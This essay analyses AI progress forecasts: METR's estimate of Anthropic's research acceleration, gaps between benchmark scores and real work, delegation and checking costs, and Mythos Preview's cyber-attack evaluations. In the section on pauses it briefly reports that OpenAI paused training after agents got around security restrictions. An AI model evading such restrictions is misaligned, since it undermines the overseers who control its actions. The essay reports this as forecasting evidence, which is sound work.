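METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. New data, new staff or a research breakthrough may have started it in late 2025, but METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, a figure it called very uncertain. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, a simple reading of that figure is that it would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

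The timing fits this explanation, because the steeper growth began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Staff interviews also fit it. One researcher said people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. METR learned that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers, but that there were early signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

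In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one person doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

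METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the following 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data and compute for training or experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but its view changed several times as it received more detail, and it had little confidence in the result. It noted that some growth rates had recently risen further, so its estimate of the pace might be too low. The estimate might also be too high, because the AECI concentrates on verifiable tasks and because causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR assumed.

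The finding had consequences for Anthropic's safety commitments, because the company had promised stronger precautions once AI compressed two years of progress into one. In August it reported a speed-up of less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR got a factor of 1.97 when it used the private figures. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic later said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had crossed the threshold.

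Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in the roughly 100-page report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

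Readers can check one of the two main claims by refitting the line to the published AECI scores. The redactions leave them almost nothing with which to check the other, the 80% figure, which matters more for a forecast because it determines whether better models will keep making the next models arrive sooner.

### Objections to the assessment

Like dprkay, Ord allows for a one-off jump from the larger Mythos training run, and he reads the AECI scores as showing that progress sped up by a factor of only 1.4. In Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line through earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above it. Treating the 5.8 points as a one-off jump lowers the recent rise from 29 points a year to about 23, or 1.5 times the earlier pace.

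Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the AECI was the main evidence Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that METR relied on one ambiguous chart, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Those who rely only on public evidence have good reason to prefer a factor of about 1.5.

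Another objection is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods that others have found, and it will slow down once it reaches the front. The speed-up does look smaller when METR compares Anthropic's models with competitors' models instead of with Anthropic's own earlier ones. METR thought this might be because Anthropic was catching up, or because it had tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals had. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he came away convinced.

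Catch-up can explain part of the growth up to mid-2026. It is a less plausible explanation after that, because Claude Fable 5 had the highest ECI score of any public model by June and Anthropic's internal models continued to improve afterwards. The result may still be specific to Anthropic. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models, so it would be premature to double the growth rate assumed for the industry.

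A sceptic could also point to Anthropic's spending, which grows faster than OpenAI's. Steady growth in spending supports steady progress and presumably produced a good part of the old pace, but for the pace to double, some input has to grow faster than before. METR rules out such faster growth for training compute, but its public statement doesn't rule it out for the compute Anthropic uses for experiments or for running its own agents. Some of the gain METR attributes to AI may therefore depend on a rapidly growing inference budget, which chip supply could limit.

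These objections lower the estimate, but it still shows acceleration. They also weaken the argument against acceleration based on Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress can't speed up unless compute growth does. If METR is right about training compute, either experiment compute grew faster or algorithmic progress has become less dependent on compute as AI has taken over more of the work.

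### Pauses and deliberate slowdowns

All of these causes depend on companies continuing to train and run models, which was no longer certain in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it again paused training of its latest models after agents got around security restrictions. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

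Short pauses hardly affect the forecasts. If research stops completely for two weeks, every later milestone comes two weeks later, a delay much smaller than the uncertainty about the doubling time. If researchers continue to improve algorithms while training is on hold, the delay is shorter. A lasting agreement to slow down would matter more. Halving the pace from January 2027 would double the doubling time, so a milestone that the trend puts in January 2028 would arrive in January 2029.

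Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such a slowdown in September. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. During that debate, Anthropic finished training Model 3 and Model 4.

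## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Rising benchmark scores matter to an employer only if the agents get more of the job done. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, METR observed that AI systems couldn't reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. METR also said it was unclear how the systems' rapid gains corresponded to real-world impact.

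### What the tasks leave out

Witkin quotes METR's list of systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, so solutions have to fit a set format and require few value judgements. Agents don't have to coordinate or compete with anyone. They rarely have to make a limited resource last, and mistakes have serious consequences in very few tasks.

Most real work also draws on context that METR's contractors and agents lack, such as earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. Suppose a bug takes a contractor three hours to fix, but someone who knows the project could fix it in 20 minutes. METR would count it as a three-hour task, even though an agent that fixes it saves the company only 20 minutes of work.

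Tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Benchmark scores could therefore rise faster than performance on the parts of a job that are hard to score.

### Messy tasks and human reviewers

To see whether its results would carry over to real work, METR first compared messier and cleaner tasks within its own suite. In 2025 it rated the longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 properties, such as a changing environment or a mistake that the agent can't undo. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length, but agents improved at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. All of these tasks were fairly tidy, however. The average score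 was about 3 and none scored above 8, whereas METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

On a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's, a drop of 8 percentage points in the success rate near the 50% mark is roughly equivalent to making the task 0.8 doublings longer. If each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by that much, the horizon for tasks with a messiness score of 8 would be four doublings shorter than for tasks with a score of 3, or about one-sixteenth as long.

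Agents also do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. In follow-up work in August 2025, METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of the solutions that METR reviewed was ready to merge. Many lacked adequate tests or documentation, or had untidy code. A solution that passed the tests could still save a developer most of the work, since METR estimated that finishing one would take another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

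In March 2026 METR published a larger test with SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of those that passed the automatic tests. The estimate allows for maintainers also rejecting some good human code. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to reviewers' comments. Better instructions or a chance to revise might have made many of the rejected solutions acceptable.

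If reviewers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, fewer than 50% of attempts would be acceptable even on trivial tasks, so there would be no 50% horizon for acceptable code. But the task length at which reviewers accept a quarter of all attempts could still be measured, and it would equal METR's ordinary 50% horizon and double just as fast. METR saw tentative signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, which would mean reviewers were rejecting a growing share of passing solutions.

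METR also asked the maintainer of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, to judge agents' ideas. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times, and they could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The maintainer thought that about 70% of the ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many weren't very original.

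### Horizons in other domains

The horizon varies widely between kinds of work. METR found in follow-up research that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent has to read the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. METR's note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

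A model's horizon in visual computer use would have to double 5.3 to 6.6 times to match its software horizon, which would take 21 to 27 months at one doubling every four months. METR found similar exponential trends in the other domains it examined, so this gap may be a delay of about two years. If so, a forecast of office work based on the software chart would have the right growth rate but dates that are much too early.

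In some collections of tasks, a task's length may not predict whether AI succeeds. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track an engineer's hours, so one would expect agents to fail more often on expensive jobs. METR's note leaves this result unexplained. If such jobs don't get harder for AI as they get longer, they have no meaningful time horizon, and a trend in METR's horizon can't be used to forecast how agents will do on them.

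### The developer trials

Measuring how much time AI saves people avoids the need to define success on a task. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%. Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the models they used, had a 50% horizon of about an hour on METR's suite at the time.

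That result is out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that more recent models speed developers up materially. The raw estimates, published in February 2026, were time savings of 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings were larger, because some developers declined to take part or left out tasks they expected AI to speed up.

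This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and saves nothing on the others. The total saving is 25%, but if developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving falls to 17%. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures how much work they finish in a day. METR considers the original design unreliable for these reasons and is looking for alternatives, such as analysing transcripts of agents' work.

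The two trials therefore show that models went from slowing experienced developers down to speeding them up, but they don't show by how much, so they don't give a growth rate to compare with the benchmark trend.

### Tasks that require judgement

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks that a program can't easily score. In one, agents designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own work, so the graders knew what a useful design looks like.

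Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These reports conflict unless a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for METR to adopt, and the account doesn't define the bar. The evidence that models improved over the year is therefore better than the evidence that any design was worth using.

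In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR may have taken the task from Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that it had used in September when testing Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026).

METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. People have to grade every answer, so many runs are expensive, and graders may disagree. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a separate test called InnovationEval, where early evidence suggests that AI can't yet automate AI R&D.

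### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct evidence on real work comes from AI companies' records of how often agents complete the tasks employees give them. OpenAI published such figures on 18 November 2026. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

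Success depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
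| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest rate in the table is for writing code, where benchmark scores are most impressive. Software that serves a company's models has to work with a lot of other internal software, which self-contained benchmark tasks don't require.

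Part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, as OpenAI warns in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad*. Suppose researchers asked agents only to monitor training runs and to write serving code. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved. The bias can also go the other way, because people who trust a better agent may give it harder problems.

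OpenAI explained its basic method in September. An AI classifier reads the records of agents' work, judges whether they succeeded and sorts the tasks by how long a person would probably need. OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If many of those were failures, the true success rate is lower than reported. The human times are estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks.

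In the same September post, OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. The human direction explains why this sounds far more capable than an agent that completes a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of that length.

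Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so readers can compare its level with OpenAI's but can't see a trend.

### Naam's argument

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these company records to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what agents can do. By his reading, agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He compares these figures with 80% horizons extrapolated from models' ECI scores, which are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, or about six and nine hours.

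Naam also argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario predict. He blames the lack of real data more than the forecasters, and acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team was predicting task lengths on METR's scale and had warned that real tasks might differ. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to reply to a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's horizon and the ECI.

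Part of the 33-fold gap may come from a difference in whose time is measured. Naam notes that an expert in a particular field may be as much as ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR times. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take two and a half hours on METR's scale, and the gap would be about threefold. This is the most favourable case for the extrapolators, because ten is the upper end of the estimate and OpenAI's September description doesn't specify whose time it means.

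The extrapolated horizons are also uncertain because they apply the five-point rule to METR's weaker 80% measurement. METR measured a horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times OpenAI's figure of 16 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers were using later models by October.

An 80% threshold is especially sensitive to failures that no agent could avoid. If a fifth of all requests are impossible as stated, even a perfect agent can't do better than 80%. If a tenth are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures, having a tenth of requests be impossible would cut the measured 80% horizon by about two-thirds and the 50% horizon by less than 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, and he finds that uncertainty in the adjustment has little effect on any of his overall conclusions.

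### The same data at 50% and 80%

OpenAI's success rates can be converted into horizons with METR's logistic curve. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. These are one doubling apart, so the slope for October is

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.35}{0.65} = -0.16 + 0.62 = 0.46$$

The 50% horizon is then $0.16/0.46 \approx 0.35$ doublings below 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours, or 16 minutes. The other column comes from the same calculation for March.

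| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

The length of real work tasks at OpenAI that agents could complete with a 50% success rate doubled at a pace between METR's seven-month trend and the faster trend since 2024, but the length they could complete with an 80% success rate hardly grew. The same four percentages can therefore support either the extrapolators or Naam.

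The horizons differ because agents improved most on long tasks. Between March and October, their odds of success rose 2.9-fold on tasks of two to four hours and 3.6-fold on tasks of four to eight hours. This flattened the curve, so the 50% point moved a long way while the 80% point barely moved. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern in METR's measurements. The Decoder reported that it held the record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models.

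The 80% figures here extend the curve far below the shortest tasks used to fit it, so small errors can change them greatly. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon would have fallen from 22 to 16 minutes by October. If it had been 15%, the horizon would have almost tripled, from 6 minutes to 16. With the same changes, growth in the 50% horizon ranges from twofold to nearly fourfold. Naam's estimate is probably firmer than one based on two groups of tasks because he used charts that cover several task lengths, but June to October is a short period for inferring a trend.

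METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because its 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. OpenAI's figures are some evidence that this doesn't hold for real work. A flatter curve of success rate against task length could mean that agents are getting better at long tasks but still failing because of misunderstood instructions, missing permissions or broken tools, which can cause a short task to fail as easily as a long one.

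### A delay or a slower rate

If real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor $g$, the real horizon is $H(t)/g$. It doubles as fast as the benchmark horizon and reaches any given length later by

$$\text{delay} = d \cdot \log_2 g$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. Even a large gap then causes a limited delay.

| Gap between benchmark and real work | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Delay if it doubles every 7 months |
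|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33 times | 20 months | 35 months |
| 41 times | 21 months | 38 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |

Naam makes the same point, writing that exponential change overcomes discrepancies of this size. His figures of 33 and 41 therefore refute forecasts that treat benchmark hours as working hours, but the gap would count against the forecast rate of exponential growth only if it widened over time.

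We can check whether the gap between the benchmark and real horizons is growing by using OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, which has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the same Russian article. At five points per doubling, the benchmark horizon should have grown 3.8-fold between March and October if that pace held. The real 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, which widened the gap by about 40%, while the real 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, so the gap at that level almost tripled.

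The 40% is well within the error of the estimate, and METR's measurements don't confirm it. In March, OpenAI's real 50% horizon was about one-nineteenth of METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview (at least 16 hours). In September, it was about one-eighteenth of METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours), so the ratio hardly changed. The comparison is crude, since METR's two figures come from different task suites and different companies' models.

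These rates lead to very different forecasts for week-long work. The table shows when OpenAI's October horizons would reach 40 hours at each rate.

| Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | At OpenAI's pace from March to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | March 2028 | March 2029 | July 2028 |
| 80% | March 2029 | end of 2030 | early 2038 |

A company whose researchers check every result can plan with the upper row, where agents succeed at half of real week-long tasks about two years after GPT-6 Astra reached that length on METR's benchmark. OpenAI's recent pace puts that date between the dates implied by the two benchmark rates. A company that wants to hand over work without checking it needs at least the success rate in the lower row, and that date depends almost entirely on whether the slow growth of 2026 continues.

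The gap may grow because laboratories train on tasks that a program can score. METR also says that it mostly builds tasks that models may be able to do within one or two years, which leaves out work they won't be able to do until later. The messiness study and the trends in other domains suggest a constant gap, but both rely on benchmark tasks and mostly older models. Records of real work that tracked a fixed mix of tasks for several years could settle the question. Existing records cover only a few months at OpenAI and a single period at Google, and Naam notes that Anthropic, whose progress METR found to be accelerating, hasn't released comparably detailed data.

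## Why usefulness can jump while the indices rise smoothly

Even an accurate forecast of the indices may not show when agents will become useful for a particular job. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) raised an early version of this objection in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that scaling laws predict a model's overall performance but not its particular abilities, just as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

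GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is one example. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8% of three-digit additions right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Even if errors per digit fell smoothly, the jump matters to someone who needs correct sums, because a model that is right 8% of the time is useless as a calculator.

Ganguli and colleagues also described a surprise that better scoring can't remove. People can give a general-purpose model any input, so its developer may not learn of an ability until someone happens to ask for it. They still thought averages were good enough for investors. A company can't know which search results a better model will improve, but it can expect results to improve overall and budget for that. Their objection therefore counts more against forecasts of a particular use than against forecasts of total demand.

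### When delegation starts to pay

The cost of checking an agent's work can turn gradual progress into a sudden change in use. Suppose a task takes a person $T$ hours, and the agent succeeds with probability $p$. The person spends $r$ hours checking the result and does the task by hand if the agent failed. Delegation saves time on average when

$$r + (1-p)\,T < T \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{r}{T}$$

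This is a simple case of the cost formula in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's *Delegation and Verification under AI* (2026). The simple case assumes that running the agent costs nothing, that the check catches every failure and that a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping. If a four-hour task takes two hours to check, delegation wastes time at any success rate below 50%. If the check takes one hour, the threshold is 25%.

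Suppose an office has 100 different four-hour tasks. Checking a task takes between 45% and 55% of the time needed to do it, with the tasks spread evenly over that range. The agent starts with a success rate of 40%, and its time horizon doubles every four months. On the curve fitted to OpenAI's October figures, each doubling raises its odds of success by 58%.

| Month | Success rate | Tasks worth delegating | Working time saved |
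|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 46% | 6 | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 64 | 2% |
| 6 | 57% | 100 | 7% |
| 8 | 63% | 100 | 13% |

Between months 2 and 6, the office goes from delegating almost nothing to delegating everything, while the success rate rises by only 11 percentage points and the ECI would rise by about five points. The time saved grows much more slowly than delegation, because delegating a task that has just passed its threshold saves almost no time. Usage figures can therefore jump well before output does.

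Faster checking has a larger effect on output. If the office in month 6 could check each task in 24 minutes, a tenth of the time needed to do it, the saving would jump from 7% to 47% with the same agent. Programmers often have automatic tests that do part of the checking, which may be one reason agents caught on in programming first.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar result with a more general model, in which a worker chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. The worker does best to delegate a task either completely or not at all, so a tiny difference in skill at checking can flip the decision. This result depends on the benefits and drawbacks of delegating growing in proportion to the share of work delegated. They also show that a better AI can leave the employer worse off. The worker puts in the effort of checking, while the employer bears much of the harm from mistakes,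 so the worker may sensibly check less than the employer wants.

### Measured checking times

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides real checking times. This OpenAI paper introduces a benchmark built from professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, in 44 occupations. Experts compared each AI result with a human professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, as equal or better in 47.6% of cases.

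OpenAI's announcement said models could complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that the accompanying paper estimates a speed-up of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert has reviewed the output and redone what failed. An expert needs 404 minutes to do the average task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version, so delegating saves time only if the model succeeds more than 27% of the time. Ignoring the model's running time, a 50% success rate gives a speed-up of 1.3 times, 75% gives 1.9 and 90% gives 2.7. With running time included, Lijo estimates that a version of GPT-5 that never failed would give a speed-up of at most 3.6 times if an expert still reviewed everything.

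To pass that limit, people have to stop checking some of the work. Lijo calculates that this makes sense once the model's error rate falls below

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error, $R$ is the time to repair it, and $c$ is the time lost if nobody catches it. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and an uncaught error costs ten hours, the threshold is 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model is that reliable, someone would have to check 352 of its drafts and find no errors. By this standard, a model may be good enough to work unchecked long before its users can know that it is.

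Lijo also tested how an AI reviewer checks another AI's draft briefs, which contained figures from company filings. Lijo told the reviewer how often the drafting model made mistakes. The reviewer checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the error rate at which checking stopped being worthwhile. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The reviewer was a single model with explicit instructions about costs, so people may switch less abruptly.

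### The last manual step

The steps that people still do by hand also limit the gain. If AI takes over a share $f$ of the working time in a process and does its part instantly, the speed-up can't exceed

$$S = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Automating 90% of a process allows at most a tenfold speed-up, and automating 99% allows at most a hundredfold. Going from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit by the same factor as going from zero to 90%. If the automated share starts at 50% and grows by ten percentage points every six months, the limit rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and then 10, and disappears when the share reaches 100%.

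*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) combines this limit with the time needed for checking. In its model, AI can carry out several consecutive steps while a person checks only the last result. For example, a data scientist might let an agent fetch the data, analyse them and draft the report, and then read only the report. The table shows the expected human time for a process with five one-hour steps, assuming that a check takes half an hour however many steps precede it and that a person redoes by hand whatever fails the check.

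| Success rate per step | Check after every step | One check at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.5 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 3.0 hours | 2.5 hours |
| 95% | 2.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 99% | 2.6 hours | 0.7 hours |

If AI gets each step right 80% of the time, a company does better to check every step. Further progress then helps the company little until it reorganises the work, after which human time falls quickly. Checking at one or two points in between would make the change more gradual. Demirer and colleagues conclude that small improvements in AI may do almost nothing for a while and then abruptly change how a company divides the work. They found in data on real occupations and business processes that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, as their model predicts. That supports chaining, but it doesn't show that any company has gone through the abrupt change.

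The last manual step can also make usefulness plateau. A better model may not remove that step if it involves meeting a client, waiting for a regulator or taking legal responsibility. If the automated share of the work then stops at 90%, for example, the speed-up stays at ten times or less while benchmark scores keep rising.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is a useful test of the objection. Marcus, citing a graph by Naam, judged it "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. Its results in computer security were more striking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in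 three of ten attempts.

The number of steps completed changed less abruptly. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. An increase from half of the steps to just over two-thirds was enough to raise complete runs from none to three in ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 finished three. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

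The case is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears, because the index may not have risen smoothly. Epoch AI had not published a score for Mythos Preview when Todd reviewed the evidence, so the claim that the model was on trend depended on outside estimates. Naam said he had used Claude to convert Anthropic's score to Epoch AI's scale. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says the conversion may contain errors, because the graph's score for an older model looks wrong. It also gives a by-eye estimate that the score on Anthropic's scale rose about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, a gain that had previously taken about six months.

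An index limited to security also shows a jump. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and finds Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A general index can hide such a jump because it covers many subjects. In a simple average of ten subjects, a ten-point jump in one raises the average by one point. Some of the apparent contrast between smooth scores and sudden usefulness therefore comes from comparing a broad index with a narrow use.

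The practical effects appeared over the following months. Epoch AI counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity software flaws disclosed by 21 major vendors and open-source projects in June, and about 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the following monthly numbers for all organisations that report flaws.

| Month in 2026 | High- and critical-severity flaws disclosed |
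|---|---|
| February | 1,905 |
| March | 2,926 |
| April | 2,561 |
| June | 4,125 |
| August | 7,045 |
| October | 8,491 |

These figures look more like several months of fast growth than a single jump. The rise began before the April announcement, although Anthropic was using the model to look for flaws by then. Disclosure also lags behind discovery, which would make a sudden change look more gradual.

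More spending may explain part of the rise. Anthropic's programme for securing software included up to $100 million in credits for its models, and OpenAI started a similar programme. Epoch AI notes that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it outperformed earlier tools. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. Mythos Preview may have been more useful largely because both reduce the time people spend checking each report.

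People still limit how quickly the flaws get fixed. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November the models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic and these firms had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed. That number will grow because fixes take time, but a model that found flaws ten times as fast would mostly add to the backlog waiting for people to review or fix.

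### Coding agents and Anthropic's revenue

Coding agents are a better example of a change in use that the general index didn't show. When Claude became able in late 2025 to write code by itself for hours, the ECI kept rising at about its usual pace. Yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company's staff merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

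Those two percentages don't show how much of the change came in late 2025, and a share of code doesn't measure the code's value. But a reader commented on Marcus's post that most developers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, review each result and keep only what works. If that is right, the checking model fits how they use it. When reviews are quick, this is worthwhile even at a modest success rate.

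Judging by its revenue, the change seems to have surprised even Anthropic, which knew its models' scores and its customers' habits better than any outside forecaster. The French news site Clubic reported in May 2026 that, according to Dario Amodei, revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while Anthropic had planned its capacity for tenfold growth a year. Over a single quarter, those rates amount to about threefold growth, compared with the 1.8-fold growth Anthropic had planned for.

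Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because some of it comes from customers who switch from competitors and some from companies that are only experimenting. A burst of growth is also weak evidence of how fast revenue will grow in later years. Marcus mocks a projection that Anthropic's revenue would reach $2 trillion in 2030 by comparing it to expecting a baby who doubled in weight in four months to keep doing so until college. If a threshold caused the burst, growth should slow once most of the customers for whom agents are now worth the price have adopted them.

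### Rising scores without rising profits

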